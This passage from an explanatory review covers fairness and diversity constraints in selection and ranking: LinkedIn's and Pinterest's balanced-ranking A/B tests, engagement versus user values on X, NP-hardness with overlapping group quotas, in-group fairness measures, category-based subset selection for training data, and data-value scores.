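The earlier algorithms sorted nearby items into clusters and took at most one item from each. Meeting the quotas could require clusters that were long chains of neighbors, with up to one link per group, and the guarantee weakened as the chains grew.

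Ansari and colleagues first fill each group's quota separately with the farthest-item rule, which keeps members of the same group at least half the best distance apart. Members of different groups may still be too close. In each repair, the algorithm replaces one such item, along with any items that conflict with the replacements, with a set that restores every group's count. Each repair leaves fewer items with a neighbor that is too close, so the process ends after at most k repairs.

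For two groups, the algorithm can build each repair directly, and its guarantee of one half is the best possible. For more groups, it searches every set of replacements up to a certain size, which the proof shows never needs to exceed (2m + 1)^m − 1 items, where m is the number of groups. That limit is 342 items for three groups and 6,560 for four, and four is the smallest number of groups above two for which the guarantee is new. Trying every set of that size is infeasible, so for more than two groups the result shows what is possible in principle but does not yet give a practical method.

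## Balancing ranked results on LinkedIn and Pinterest: live tests of engagement

The losses described so far come from formulas, simulations and stored data, where scores substitute for people's actual behavior. A company with millions of users can measure the loss directly with an A/B test, in which it shows balanced results to a random group of users and compares their behavior with everyone else's. LinkedIn and Pinterest have both published such tests, and neither company found that balancing its results reduced engagement.

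### A floor at every rank

Recruiters search LinkedIn for candidates to contact about a job. A model scores the candidates by how likely they are to lead to a successful hire, and recruiters see 25 per page. Most recruiters start at the top, so a list can include enough women overall but still place them where few recruiters look.

*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) sets a minimum and a maximum for each group's count among the first k results, for every value of k. If p is the group's target share, the minimum is p × k rounded down and the maximum is p × k rounded up. LinkedIn sets p to the group's share of the candidates who match the search.

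LinkedIn's greedy re-ranker fills one place at a time:

1. If any group is about to fall below its floor, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group below its ceiling.

Suppose 40% of the matching candidates are women. The top men score 95, 94, 92 and 90, and the top women score 91 and 88.

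| Rank | Minimum number of women so far | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Man, 95 |
| 2 | 0 | Man, 94 |
| 3 | 1 | Woman, 91 |
| 4 | 1 | Man, 92 |
| 5 | 2 | Woman, 88 |

Ranking by score alone would put only one woman in the top five, in fourth place. The floors move her up to third and add a second woman, while the total score falls only from 462 to 460.

When higher places count for more, requiring minimum group representation at every rank reduces the total score slightly more than requiring it only across the whole selection. In the admissions example of Zehlike and colleagues, proportional representation at every rank also moves a woman who scores 11 ahead of a man who scores 12, which raises the loss in position-discounted score from 2.7% to 3.2%.

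The greedy re-ranker always meets the minimum for each group when there are two or three groups and enough candidates in each, but it can fail with four or more. Suppose two groups should each have 40% of the list and two others 10% each. If the best candidates come from the two small groups, the re-ranker gives them the first two places. At rank 3, the two large groups each need a candidate, but there is only one place.

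Geyik and colleagues prove that another of their algorithms always meets every group's floor. It adds a candidate only when a group's floor rises, then moves that candidate above lower-scoring ones as long as nobody drops below the last rank their group's floor allows. In simulations with two to ten groups, the simple greedy method kept more of the total score than the stricter algorithms. LinkedIn chose the greedy method because it was easy to build and only had to balance gender.

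### LinkedIn's three-week test

In 2018, LinkedIn showed the re-ranked lists to a random half of its recruiters for three weeks, in a test with hundreds of thousands of users.

| Measure | Ranking by score | Balanced ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Searches that met the gender floors at every rank | 33% | 95% |
| Average skew in the top 100 for the worse-represented gender | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | Baseline | Within 1% |
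| Messages that candidates answered positively | Baseline | Within 1% |

Skew is the natural logarithm of the ratio of a group's share of the results to its target share. An average of −0.259 means the worse-represented gender had about 77% of its target share, and −0.011 means about 99%. The differences in messages were not statistically significant, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranker to all its recruiters worldwide.

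The small effect on messages is plausible because the re-ranker had to change relatively little. If women make up 40% of the matching candidates and hold 77% of their target share, they have about 31 of the top 100 places. Reaching 40 takes nine swaps, and the women who move up were probably just below the cut-off.

Total messages are an incomplete measure of success, however. They do not reveal whether recruiters contacted more women, or whether anyone got a job.

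### An outside audit in 2025

Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, tested the search without LinkedIn's help. They collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates from 78 searches and inferred gender from first names. To assess gender balance, they focused on searches that returned every matching candidate.

Women were underrepresented in the top 25 in nearly every search. The gap had almost disappeared by about rank 75, but by then a recruiter would have read three pages. In the 12 searches with the most complete data, average skew was significantly worse than LinkedIn's reported −0.011 at ranks 25, 50, 75 and 100. Women were also about seven percentage points more likely than men to drop out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to the next.

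Rounding can't explain much of this gap, since a working floor leaves a group less than one person short at any rank. Behzad and colleagues also subtracted the best possible skew at each rank and still found a gap. Wrong guesses about gender are also an unlikely cause, because errors unrelated to rank would make a gap look smaller.

LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019. The auditors also used a cheaper version of the product, which hides candidates outside the recruiter's extended network, so the lists they saw may differ from the ones LinkedIn balances. They think LinkedIn probably still adjusts for gender in some way, because the gap shrinks further down the list. The audit suggests that a successful trial does not guarantee balanced results years later, though it does not invalidate the 2018 test.

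Extending the floors to race would be harder. LinkedIn knows the race or ethnicity of only about 6% of its US members, according to *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), so it would have to rely on estimates for the rest.

### Taking turns on Pinterest

Pinterest is a site where people search for and save images, called Pins. *Representation Online Matters* (Silva, Juneja and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company diversified the skin tones in its fashion and beauty results. A computer vision model assigns each image that shows skin to a skin-tone range. The groups therefore consist of images, and Pinterest does not try to infer the user's own skin tone or ethnicity.

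Pinterest's first method was round-robin re-ranking. It makes a separate list for each skin-tone range, sorted by utility score, and takes the top Pin from each list in turn. When a list runs out, the method can skip it. Pins without a skin tone keep their original places.

Only Pins above a minimum score can be promoted, which limits the loss from each swap. Without this threshold, a very poor match from a range with few relevant images could end up near the top.

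Round-robin is fast and simple, but it promotes a Pin that barely passes the threshold as readily as one that nearly ranked first. It is also hard to extend to several attributes, because each combination of skin tone and topic would need its own list.

### Putting a price on similarity

Pinterest's second method uses a version of the determinant score that includes utility. Each Pin i has a utility u_i, and each pair of Pins has a similarity s. The method multiplies each similarity by e^(θu) for both Pins in the pair, where θ is a number that the designer chooses. For two Pins, the determinant is then

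e^(2θu_1) × e^(2θu_2) × (1 − s²).

Taking the natural logarithm turns the product into a sum. For a selection Y of any size,

log-determinant = 2θ × (sum of the utilities in Y) + log det(S_Y),

where S_Y is the matrix of similarities between the selected Pins. The last term is the diversity term. It is zero when the Pins are unrelated and becomes more negative as they become more alike.

Suppose there are two places and four Pins:

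| Pin | Utility | Skin-tone range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | 4 |

Pin A's similarity is 0.9 to B, 0.6 to C and 0.1 to D. The best pair in this example includes Pin A at any positive θ, so we only need to choose the second Pin.

| Pair | Total utility | Diversity term | Score at θ = 0.5 | Score at θ = 1 | Score at θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.7 | −1.66 | 0.04 | 1.74 | **11.94** |
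| A and C | 1.5 | −0.45 | 1.05 | **2.55** | 11.55 |
| A and D | 1.2 | −0.01 | **1.19** | 2.39 | 9.59 |

At θ = 0.5, diversity matters most and the method selects the two least similar Pins. At θ = 1, it selects a pair with a more useful Pin but a smaller difference in skin tone. At θ = 4, it selects the same pair as top-k selection. The selected pair changes at θ values of about 0.73 and 3.04.

The parameter θ therefore sets how much utility can be traded for a gain in diversity. Replacing B with C loses 0.2 in utility and gains about 1.21 in the diversity term, so the swap is worthwhile as long as 2θ × 0.2 is less than 1.21. A floor would include a Pin from range 4 however low it scored, whereas the determinant method leaves the range out when including it would reduce utility too much. The determinant method can therefore protect utility better than a floor, but it doesn't guarantee any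 group a place.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so Pinterest builds the list greedily, at each step adding the Pin that raises the log-determinant most. It compares each new Pin with only the last few selected, assuming that users mind similar images less when they are far apart in the list. It can also stop re-ranking after a set number of Pins to save time.

### Why balancing has to start before ranking

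Before re-ranking, Pinterest's retrieval stage narrows billions of Pins to hundreds or thousands of candidates. If none of them shows dark skin, neither round-robin nor the determinant method can add one that does. Pinterest therefore changed retrieval as well, in a different way for each part of the site.

For the home feed of new users, the system fetches extra candidates until every range has a minimum number, then picks from each range in turn to bring the list back to its normal size. Fetching more takes longer, so Pinterest capped the search at twice the normal number of candidates.

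Related Products recommends items similar to one the user has selected. Many machines each search part of the collection and pass on only their closest matches. Pinterest had each machine also keep the closest matches in each skin-tone range. This takes less computation than a wider search because the machines have already measured how close those Pins are.

In text search, Pinterest can require a minimum share of candidates to come from a given range. The system accepts any matching Pin at first. Once it needs all the remaining places to meet the minimum, it accepts only Pins from that range. Stoyanovich and colleagues use the same kind of forced acceptance in their online algorithm.

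None of these changes can make up for images that the collection lacks. LinkedIn faces a similar problem because it ranks candidates in two stages, so it balances the list after each.

### What Pinterest's tests found

Silva and colleagues measure diversity as the share of searches or requests whose top results include every skin-tone range. For Search and Related Products, they check the top ten Pins that show skin, and for the new-user feed they check the top six. Each test group had a few million users in Search and Related Products and hundreds of thousands in the new-user feed.

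| Test | Change | Diversity measure | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 5 weeks, 2020 | Round-robin added | +250% | Increased |
| Search, 3 weeks, 2021 | Determinant method replaced round-robin | Little change | Increased |
| Search, 4 weeks, 2022 | Retrieval diversified | +14% | Increased |
| Related Products, 10 weeks, 2020 | Round-robin added | +270% | Neutral |
| Related Products, 4 weeks, 2022 | Determinant method replaced round-robin | Small decrease | Clicks, long clicks and saves up more than 5% |
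| Related Products, 11 weeks, 2022–23 | Retrieval diversified | About +1% | Not reported |
| New-user feed, 6 weeks, 2021 | Turns by topic first, then skin tone | +109% | Neutral |
| New-user feed, 4 weeks, 2021 | Turns by skin tone only | +650% | Neutral |
| New-user feed, 4 weeks, 2022 | Retrieval diversified | +63% | Not reported |

In the first Related Products test, the Pins that people engaged with also became more varied in skin tone, so users were engaging with the promoted images. When the determinant method replaced round-robin in Related Products, the share of users who made a purchase rose by 1.3%.

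Retrieving more diverse candidates did not always make the final results much more diverse. In Related Products, changes to retrieval raised diversity by 8% among the candidates but by only about 1% in the top results. The researchers say they need to retune the ranking stage to make use of the more varied candidates.

All these figures are relative, so a 250% increase could mean a rise from 2% of searches to 7%, or from 28% to 98%. The starting point is still limited, because the measure cannot exceed 100%. A 250% increase multiplies it by 3.5, so at most 29% of the fashion and beauty searches showed every range beforehand. By the same reasoning, the share for new-user feeds was at most 13%.

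The evidence also comes from Pinterest, the company that built the system. It does not give the size of the engagement gains in Search, or margins of error for the neutral results. Pinterest chose fashion and beauty partly because research showed that users wanted more varied skin tones there, so the results may not carry over to topics where users have shown no such interest.

### How engagement can rise

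Silva and colleagues suggest that the earlier systems were below the Pareto frontier, the curve that shows the highest possible engagement for each level of diversity. A system below this curve can improve both, while one already on it can become more diverse only by losing engagement.

Round-robin can't have raised the total predicted score of the top results, but engagement in Search rose, so the scores must have predicted engagement imperfectly. Perhaps the model scored each Pin alone, without accounting for how dull a set of similar images can be. The model may also have underrated Pins that the old system seldom showed, because its training data included few clicks on them.

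A study without live users could not have found this. *FARE* (2026), which re-ranks financial content to balance its exposure, uses a model to estimate how much engagement is lost, because no user saw the new rankings. If the estimate comes from the same predictions that produced the original order, a different order can never appear better.

The neutral results are weaker evidence for the Pareto explanation, because they would also fit a system already on the curve, at a point where more diversity reduces engagement too little for the test to detect. Replacing round-robin in Related Products looks more like a trade-off, since diversity fell slightly and engagement rose by more than 5%. Round-robin produced less engagement than a better way of balancing, though it may have caused no detectable loss compared with an unbalanced ranking.

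More recent work at Pinterest supports the idea that "visually repetitive content is less engaging", as the company put it in a post quoted by Social Media Today. Its main home feed used a determinant method from 2021, and removing that method reduced a measure of time spent, according to daily.dev.

In early 2025, Pinterest's home feed switched to a faster method called sliding spectrum decomposition. *PaletteID* (2026) explains that this method also rewards items that differ from those already selected, by measuring how much each item adds to the volume spanned by the items' vectors. Pinterest later added a penalty for placing lower-quality items close together, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026). These changes spread out similar content in general, so they don't guarantee a place for any skin tone.

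Changes to retrieval have also improved both variety and engagement. *Synergizing Implicit and Explicit User Interests* (2025) reports two-week live tests of a system that finds Pins using both the interests a user has stated and those implied by past behavior. The system increased the variety of the feed and the number of Pins that people saved across the site.

### Whether engagement measures worth

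In these tests, a balanced ranking succeeds if people keep clicking, saving or sending messages. That is a good test only if people engage with what they value. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*.

In February 2023, researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and the other was the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from, and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

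Users rated the tweets chosen for engagement only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological set. Among political tweets, they rated the ones chosen for engagement 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also selected angrier tweets and more tweets hostile to the other political side. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site. For political content at least, time spent was a poor guide to what users said they wanted.

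The type of engagement matters too. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 US users with the users' stated values, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts that users followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the values that X's ranking amplified tended to conflict with the users' own (correlation −0.15).

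Likes and reposts generally matched people's values. Replies matched them much less well, and Democrats' replies slightly favored posts that conflicted with their values, perhaps because people reply to argue. X's published code has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which arguing with a post brings more posts like it, but they have not tested this, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people.

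Pinterest's results are probably better evidence of worth than a rise in replies or time spent, because saving a Pin or buying a product is a deliberate choice, more like a repost than an angry reply. LinkedIn's count of positive answers to recruiters' messages is stronger in one way, because both the recruiter and the candidate must be interested. But if recruiters underrate women, their messages will reflect that bias, and the test will understate the value of a balanced list.

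Some services, such as the French platform pass Culture, aim to broaden their users' cultural habits. *Diversified recommendations of cultural activities with personalized determinantal point processes* (Ibrahim, Bederina and colleagues, 2025) describes how the platform uses a determinant method to do this. Clicks alone would be a poor measure of success, since users may at first click less on unfamiliar activities.

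Ranking by what people say they want also affects balance. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by the user's own ratings and kept the top ten. This selection was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward that side stayed about the same. When the researchers instead broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and users did not see more tweets from their own side. The engagement ranking had chosen about half of this small pool, so a platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil posts from the other side that users would rate highly.

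## Items that belong to several groups

The selection methods described so far mostly assume that each item belongs to one group. But a photo can show both a dog and a car, and every job applicant has both a gender and an ethnicity. Such an item takes one place but counts toward several floors, so the simple pass down a sorted list no longer works.

Suppose a selector must choose two photos, with at least one dog and at least one car. The available photos show a cat (score 10), a dog (9), a dog and a car (7), and a car (6). The two floors add up to two, so the sorted-list method reserves both places and skips the cat. It takes the dog and then the dog-and-car photo, for a total of 16. The best permitted selection is the cat and the dog-and-car photo, which total 17, because one photo meets both floors.

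The method can also make a choice that leaves no way to meet the requirements. Suppose a two-person committee needs one man and one woman, and one Black member and one White member. The candidates are a White man who scores 10, a White woman who scores 9 and a Black man who scores 8. If the selector takes the White man first, only a Black woman could complete the committee, and the pool has none. The only permitted committee is the White woman and the Black man, which leaves out the top scorer. When groups are disjoint, a selector can avoid this problem by counting reserved places, as El Halabi and colleagues do. When groups overlap, it has to check which combinations of attributes remain in the pool.

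One way around this is to treat every combination, such as Black women, as a group with its own quota. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Six attributes with four values each have 24 values in total but 4,096 combinations. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026), a study of choosing citizens' assemblies by lottery, concludes that quotas on every combination are generally not possible. There are too many combinations, and organizers often don't know how common each one is in the population.

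Quotas on separate attributes are easier to write down than quotas on combinations of attributes, but they can leave some combinations out. A ten-person panel that must have five men and five women, and also five Black and five White members, could consist entirely of White men and Black women.

### When finding any permitted selection is hard

Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2017), in *Multiwinner Voting with Fairness Constraints*, show that the difficulty of finding the best selection depends on how many groups an item can belong to. If no item belongs to more than two groups and a selection's score is the sum of its items' scores, a fast algorithm finds the best permitted selection. Each group is represented as a dot and each item as a line joining its two groups. The algorithm then chooses K lines so that the number meeting at each dot is between that group's floor and ceiling, which is a version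 of a well-understood matching problem.

When items belong to three or more groups each, even deciding whether any permitted selection exists is NP-hard. The proof starts from a known NP-hard problem, deciding whether k guards can watch every corridor in a museum. Exactly three corridors meet at every junction, and a guard at a junction can watch all three.

The museum puzzle becomes a selection problem if each junction is a candidate and each corridor is a group containing the junctions at its two ends, with a floor of one. Every candidate then belongs to three groups. A selection of k candidates meets every floor exactly when guards at those k junctions can watch every corridor. A fast method for deciding whether k candidates can meet every floor would therefore also solve the museum puzzle.

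The puzzle needs a separate group for every corridor, so the result concerns problems with many groups. When there are only a few, the selector can sort the items by their exact combination of attributes, then try every way of dividing the places among the combinations, taking the highest scorers within each. Two genders, three ethnicities and four places give at most 126 divisions to try, but three attributes of five values each and 20 places give more than 10^24.

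The problem arises when members of a citizens' assembly drop out and organizers replace them from a list of alternates. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) proves that it is NP-hard even to decide whether any set of these alternates can restore the quotas.

### What near-satisfaction buys

Loosening the quotas doesn't always make the problem easier. Celis and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can always find a selection that stays within twice, or even ten times, every ceiling, even when a selection that meets every quota exists. But their proof uses ceilings of one. When every floor and ceiling is large, a fast method can find a selection if small violations of the quotas are allowed.

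Their algorithm first selects fractions of items, which is easy, and then rounds the fractions to whole items through random swaps. If a permitted selection exists, the number of items from each group is likely to be between

(1 − 2√(ln p / L)) × floor and (1 + 2√(ln p / U)) × ceiling,

where p is the number of groups, L is the smallest floor and U is the smallest ceiling. The total score is close to the best permitted total when scores add up, and about 63% of the best when value depends on coverage.

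With ten groups, the count can be about 10% below a floor if the smallest floor is 1,000, and 30% below if it is 100. If the smallest floor is nine, the formula guarantees nothing. A guarantee of nearly meeting the floors therefore helps with a large training set but not with a twenty-place feed. A designer can compensate for the expected shortfall by setting tighter quotas, if some selection meets them.

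Loose quotas are also easy to meet. A formula in the same paper implies that a random selection of 1,000 items from a pool with ten groups will probably meet every quota if each group's floor is at least eight percentage points below its share of the pool and its ceiling is at least eight points above.

Flexibility can also prevent a large loss of value. In one example by Celis and colleagues, 200 voters rank 50 candidates for two places on a committee, and each voter judges the committee only by the member they like best. Every voter ranks candidates 1 and 2 as the top two and candidates 3 and 4 as the bottom two. Four overlapping groups must each have exactly one member on the committee, which allows either candidates 1 and 2 or candidates 3 and 4. Requiring at least one member from a fifth group, made up of candidates 3 and 4, rules out the better pair. The score then falls from 9,800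 to 200, a loss of 98%.

In this example, requiring at least one item from a group displaces the whole committee, because no single replacement satisfies the other four quotas. If the groups were disjoint, the requirement would displace at most one item. The example is extreme, and in a milder one with quotas on gender and ethnicity, the score falls by only 7%.

### Who gets passed over

The best permitted selection can treat some groups worse than others, even when it is easy to find. *Balanced Ranking with Diversity Constraints* (Yang, Gkatzelis and Stoyanovich, 2019) illustrates this with a committee of four chosen from twelve candidates. The committee must have two men, two women, and at least one member of each race.

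| | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | A (99), B (98) | E (91), F (91) | I (87), J (87) |
| Women | C (96), D (95) | G (90), H (89) | K (86), L (83) |

The highest-scoring permitted committee is A, B, G and K, with a total of 373. It includes the two best men, who are also the two best White candidates, but leaves out the two best women, the two best Black candidates and the two best Asian candidates. This never happens with a single attribute, because the selector always takes the best members of each group.

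This happens because one person can fill two quotas. K counts as both a woman and an Asian candidate, which frees a place for B. A selector that maximizes the total score picks such people from the groups that would otherwise get too few places, which are usually the lower-scoring groups. Zehlike and colleagues conclude that maximizing total score under quotas on several attributes falls short of equality of opportunity.

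A committee of A, C, E and K totals 372, only one point less, and includes the highest-scoring man, woman, White candidate and Black candidate. Yang and colleagues define two measures of in-group fairness to compare such selections. In-group fairness is how closely a selection follows the order of scores within a group, and both measures run from 0 to 1.

- The ratio measure divides the group's lowest selected score by its highest rejected score. It is 1 if nobody was passed over for a weaker member of the same group.
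- The aggregate measure looks at each selected member in turn. It adds up the scores of the selected people in the group who score at least as high, and divides by the same sum for everyone in the group. The group's result is the lowest of these fractions.

In the first committee, G is selected ahead of C and D, so the women's aggregate measure is 90/(96 + 95 + 90), or 0.32. The table compares the two committees, counting E as ahead of F.

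| Group | Ratio: A, B, G, K | Ratio: A, C, E, K | Aggregate: A, B, G, K | Aggregate: A, C, E, K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Women | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| White | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Black | 0.99 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Asian | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The ratio measure barely reflects the difference because all the scores are close together. The aggregate measure shows the imbalance more clearly because it also accounts for how many people the selector passed over.

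### Balancing the loss

Yang and colleagues balance the groups with an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Each candidate i has a variable x_i, which is 1 if the selector takes them and 0 otherwise. The program maximizes the total score while meeting every floor. For the aggregate measure, it also requires, for every candidate i in a group,

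sum of x_h × s_h ≥ q × x_i × (sum of s_h),

where s_h is candidate h's score, both sums cover everyone in the group who scores at least as high as i, and q is the in-group fairness the group must have. If i is not selected, the right side is zero and the condition has no effect.

The researchers still have to choose q for each group. They first find the highest value that all groups can share. They try 0.5, then 0.75 if that works or 0.25 if it doesn't, and keep halving the step. They fix q for the group that prevents any further increase, then raise q for the others as far as possible in the same way. This puts the worst-treated group first, then the next worst, and so on.

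They tested the method on two datasets. One was a US medical survey of 5,110 people, scored by how many times they needed medical care, with quotas on eight racial groups and two age groups. The other covered 51 US computer science departments, scored by publications, with quotas on size and region. The quotas applied at every position in the ranking.

| Data | Score lost to the quotas | Further loss, ratio measure | Further loss, aggregate measure |
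|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey, top 20 to top 100 | 28–34% | 3–7% | 1–5% |
| Departments, top 8 to top 16 | 11–20% | 1–3% | 0–9% |

Before balancing, some groups in the medical survey had in-group fairness below 0.1. Young people and American Indians fared worst, because a young American Indian filled two quotas at once. Balancing raised the lowest values but made the White group's results noticeably worse. Although the problem is NP-hard, the solver took at most a few minutes at this size.

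The quotas themselves caused most of the loss in score, so an organization that has already accepted them can usually accept the additional loss from balancing. It still has to justify the result to people like B, who would lose a place to someone with a lower score so that another group's best members were not passed over.

### A score for each category

Quotas have two other drawbacks when the items are photos for training a model. Someone has to set the numbers in advance, and a quota of ten car photos can be met with ten photos of the same car. In *Fair Subset Selection Across Overlapping Categories*, Xu, Zhang and Nguyen (2026) replace the quotas with a separate determinant score for each category. They call this fairness, but specify that the word refers to category scores, not to demographic parity or protected groups.

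To compute the dog score, their method takes the matrix of similarities between the selected photos and shrinks the entries for every photo without a dog. It multiplies that photo's row by a small weight w, and its column by w again, which multiplies the determinant by w². If n of the k selected photos show a dog, then

dog score = (1/k) × [ln det(S) − 2(k − n) × ln(1/w)],

where det(S) is the determinant for the whole selection. Each photo without a dog therefore incurs a fixed penalty, while the term for variety is the same for every category. A photo of a dog and a car avoids the penalty in both categories, so the method prefers it to an equally distinctive photo of a dog alone. The researchers call the adjusted matrices category kernels.

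The method then tries to raise the lowest category score. Using the exact minimum causes a problem when categories tie. If dogs and cars are both at the bottom, adding a dog photo leaves the minimum unchanged, so the selector gets no credit for it. Xu and colleagues use a soft minimum instead:

−τ × ln[(e^(−d_1/τ) + … + e^(−d_M/τ)) / M],

where d_1 to d_M are the category scores and τ controls how closely the result follows the lowest one. With two categories and τ = 0.1, raising the scores from 0 and 0 to 0 and 1 increases the soft minimum from 0 to 0.07, while the exact minimum stays at 0. In 50 tests on everyday photos with eight categories, a greedy selector reached a higher exact minimum by maximizing the soft minimum than by maximizing the exact minimum itself.

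### How near-duplicates trap the greedy rule

Suppose the pool contains many almost identical video frames showing the same dog and the same car, and distinctive photos of single dogs and single cars. Each frame raises both counts. Xu and colleagues show that, under the exact minimum, the greedy rule selects a photo that belongs to all the weakest categories over one that does not whenever the first photo's novelty is more than w² times the second's. Novelty is 1 for a photo unlike anything already selected and 0 for an exact copy. When w is 0.1, the rule selects a frame with novelty just over 0.01 over a dog photo with novelty 1.

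The selector can therefore fill every place with near-copies. Swapping one item at a time does not help, because replacing a frame with a dog photo lowers the car count. The added variety outweighs the lower counts only once the selector has replaced several frames with a mix of dog and car photos.

In one constructed case with ten places, two categories and w = 0.1, the greedy selection scored 1.57 below a selection of distinctive photos, more than three times what one extra member adds to a category's score. The gap can grow without limit as w shrinks. The proof covers only the exact minimum, but the researchers saw the same problem with the soft minimum.

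They also built a solver that needs more computation but adjusts the whole selection at once. It first lets each place in the selection hold a blend of many photos and improves all the blends together. It then converts the blends into actual photos and refines the selection with swaps. The conversion isn't guaranteed to work well, so they suggest also running the greedy rule and keeping whichever selection scores higher.

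### Where the costlier solver won

The solver did best on VisDrone, a collection of drone footage in which neighboring frames are nearly identical and a typical frame shows five or six kinds of object. When selecting 20 frames, it beat a strong baseline in all 11 comparisons. The baseline was the best result from greedy runs at 12 settings and 200 random starts, all refined by swaps.

The gain was small and depended on the number of places. In the five pools that the researchers tested at several sizes, the solver's average lead with 20 places was 0.05, about a sixth of what one more member adds to a category's score. With 15 places, it never beat the baseline. With 25, it beat the baseline in three of the five pools, but the average difference was less than 0.001. The solver took about 5.6 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for the greedy rule with swaps. The frames came from only 7 of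 the collection's 79 videos, and nobody trained a model on the selections, so the practical value of the higher scores is unknown.

The greedy rule did better on COCO, a collection of everyday photos with 80 categories. In a test with 100 places, it scored higher than the slower solver and took 0.6 seconds instead of 48. A simple model trained on the greedy rule's selection also recognized objects better, with a mean average precision of 34.9% against 32.8%. The solver probably did worse because one of its blends can seem to belong to many categories at once in a way that no real photo does.

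In a separate test, the greedy rule's COCO selections had high category scores but produced worse models than random choice or class-balanced sampling. Class-balanced sampling repeatedly adds a random photo from the category with the fewest photos so far.

| Selection of 100 COCO photos | Categories per photo | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.9 | 33.1% |
| Class-balanced | 3.4 | 38.9% |
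| Greedy on the soft minimum | 6.1 | 31.6% |

Xu and colleagues say this happens because the method favors photos that belong to several categories. These photos tend to be cluttered, and a simple model learns less from them.

### Rare classes without overlap

The greedy rule beat random choice most clearly on three datasets in which each picture has only one class. Two were versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small pictures, in which the most common class had 100 times as many pictures as the rarest. The third was GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photos with 43 classes. The table gives a simple model's average accuracy across all classes after training on 400 selected pictures, with its accuracy on the rarest 30% of classes in parentheses.

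| Selection | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.6% (35.5%) | 33.7% (2.2%) | 50.3% (20.8%) |
| Class-balanced | 91.3% (94.2%) | 54.2% (55.8%) | 61.5% (55.1%) |
| Greedy on the soft minimum | 90.5% (95.1%) | 53.4% (56.4%) | 56.3% (55.9%) |

Class-balanced sampling achieved most of the same benefit without a similarity matrix. The greedy rule was slightly better on rare classes here but worse overall, especially on traffic signs. With 200 places on CIFAR-100, however, it was also worse on rare classes, with 40.1% accuracy compared with 44.8% for class-balanced sampling.

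The traffic-sign result may arise because the method rewards variety across the whole selection, so it can still choose similar pictures within a class. The researchers later tried making each category's score depend on the variety of its own members, by setting w to zero and adding a tiny constant to keep the scores finite. Accuracy on GTSRB rose to 64.2% overall and 67.8% on rare classes. They chose this version after seeing the earlier results, and the original usually did better on CIFAR-10.

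The soft minimum, unlike a floor, does not guarantee any category a place. When the researchers first ran the method on CIFAR-100, with w = 0.001, it selected 400 pictures but left 11 of the 100 classes empty. One more picture raised a class's score by only 0.035, which was too little to make the soft minimum favor the empty classes at τ = 0.1. Lowering w to 10^(−30) filled every class.

The method also works poorly when there are more categories than places. On LVIS, which has 1,203 categories, the greedy rule with w = 0.001 chose 400 photos that covered 14 of the 337 rare categories, while class-balanced sampling covered 164. When about a thousand categories are tied at zero, adding a photo from one of them barely changes the soft minimum.

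## Choosing training data by value score: when class balance beats the top scores

Developers often choose training examples by a score that estimates how much each one would improve a model. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) shows that taking the top scores can produce a worse model than choosing at random. When the class labels match the real divisions in the data, taking the best-scoring examples from each class usually fixes the problem.

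### Scores for a single example

The simplest score is leave-one-out. The developer trains one model on the whole pool and another on everything except the example, and the score is the difference in performance. Retraining for every example is usually too slow, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result from a single trained model. Removing example z raises the loss on a test example by approximately

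(1/n) × g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_z,

where n is the number of training examples. The gradients g_z and g_test measure how each example's loss responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and the matrix H measures how sharply the average training loss curves. For a classifier of handwritten digits, these estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining.

Data Shapley scores each example by how much performance improves when it joins the training set, averaged over all possible orders of adding the pool's examples one at a time. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes that the scores of all the examples add up to the performance of the whole pool.

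There are far too many orders to try them all, so Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, sample some of them and stop each run once further examples make little difference. In their tests, mislabeled examples had some of the lowest scores, and removing the lowest-scoring patients from a disease-prediction dataset improved the model.

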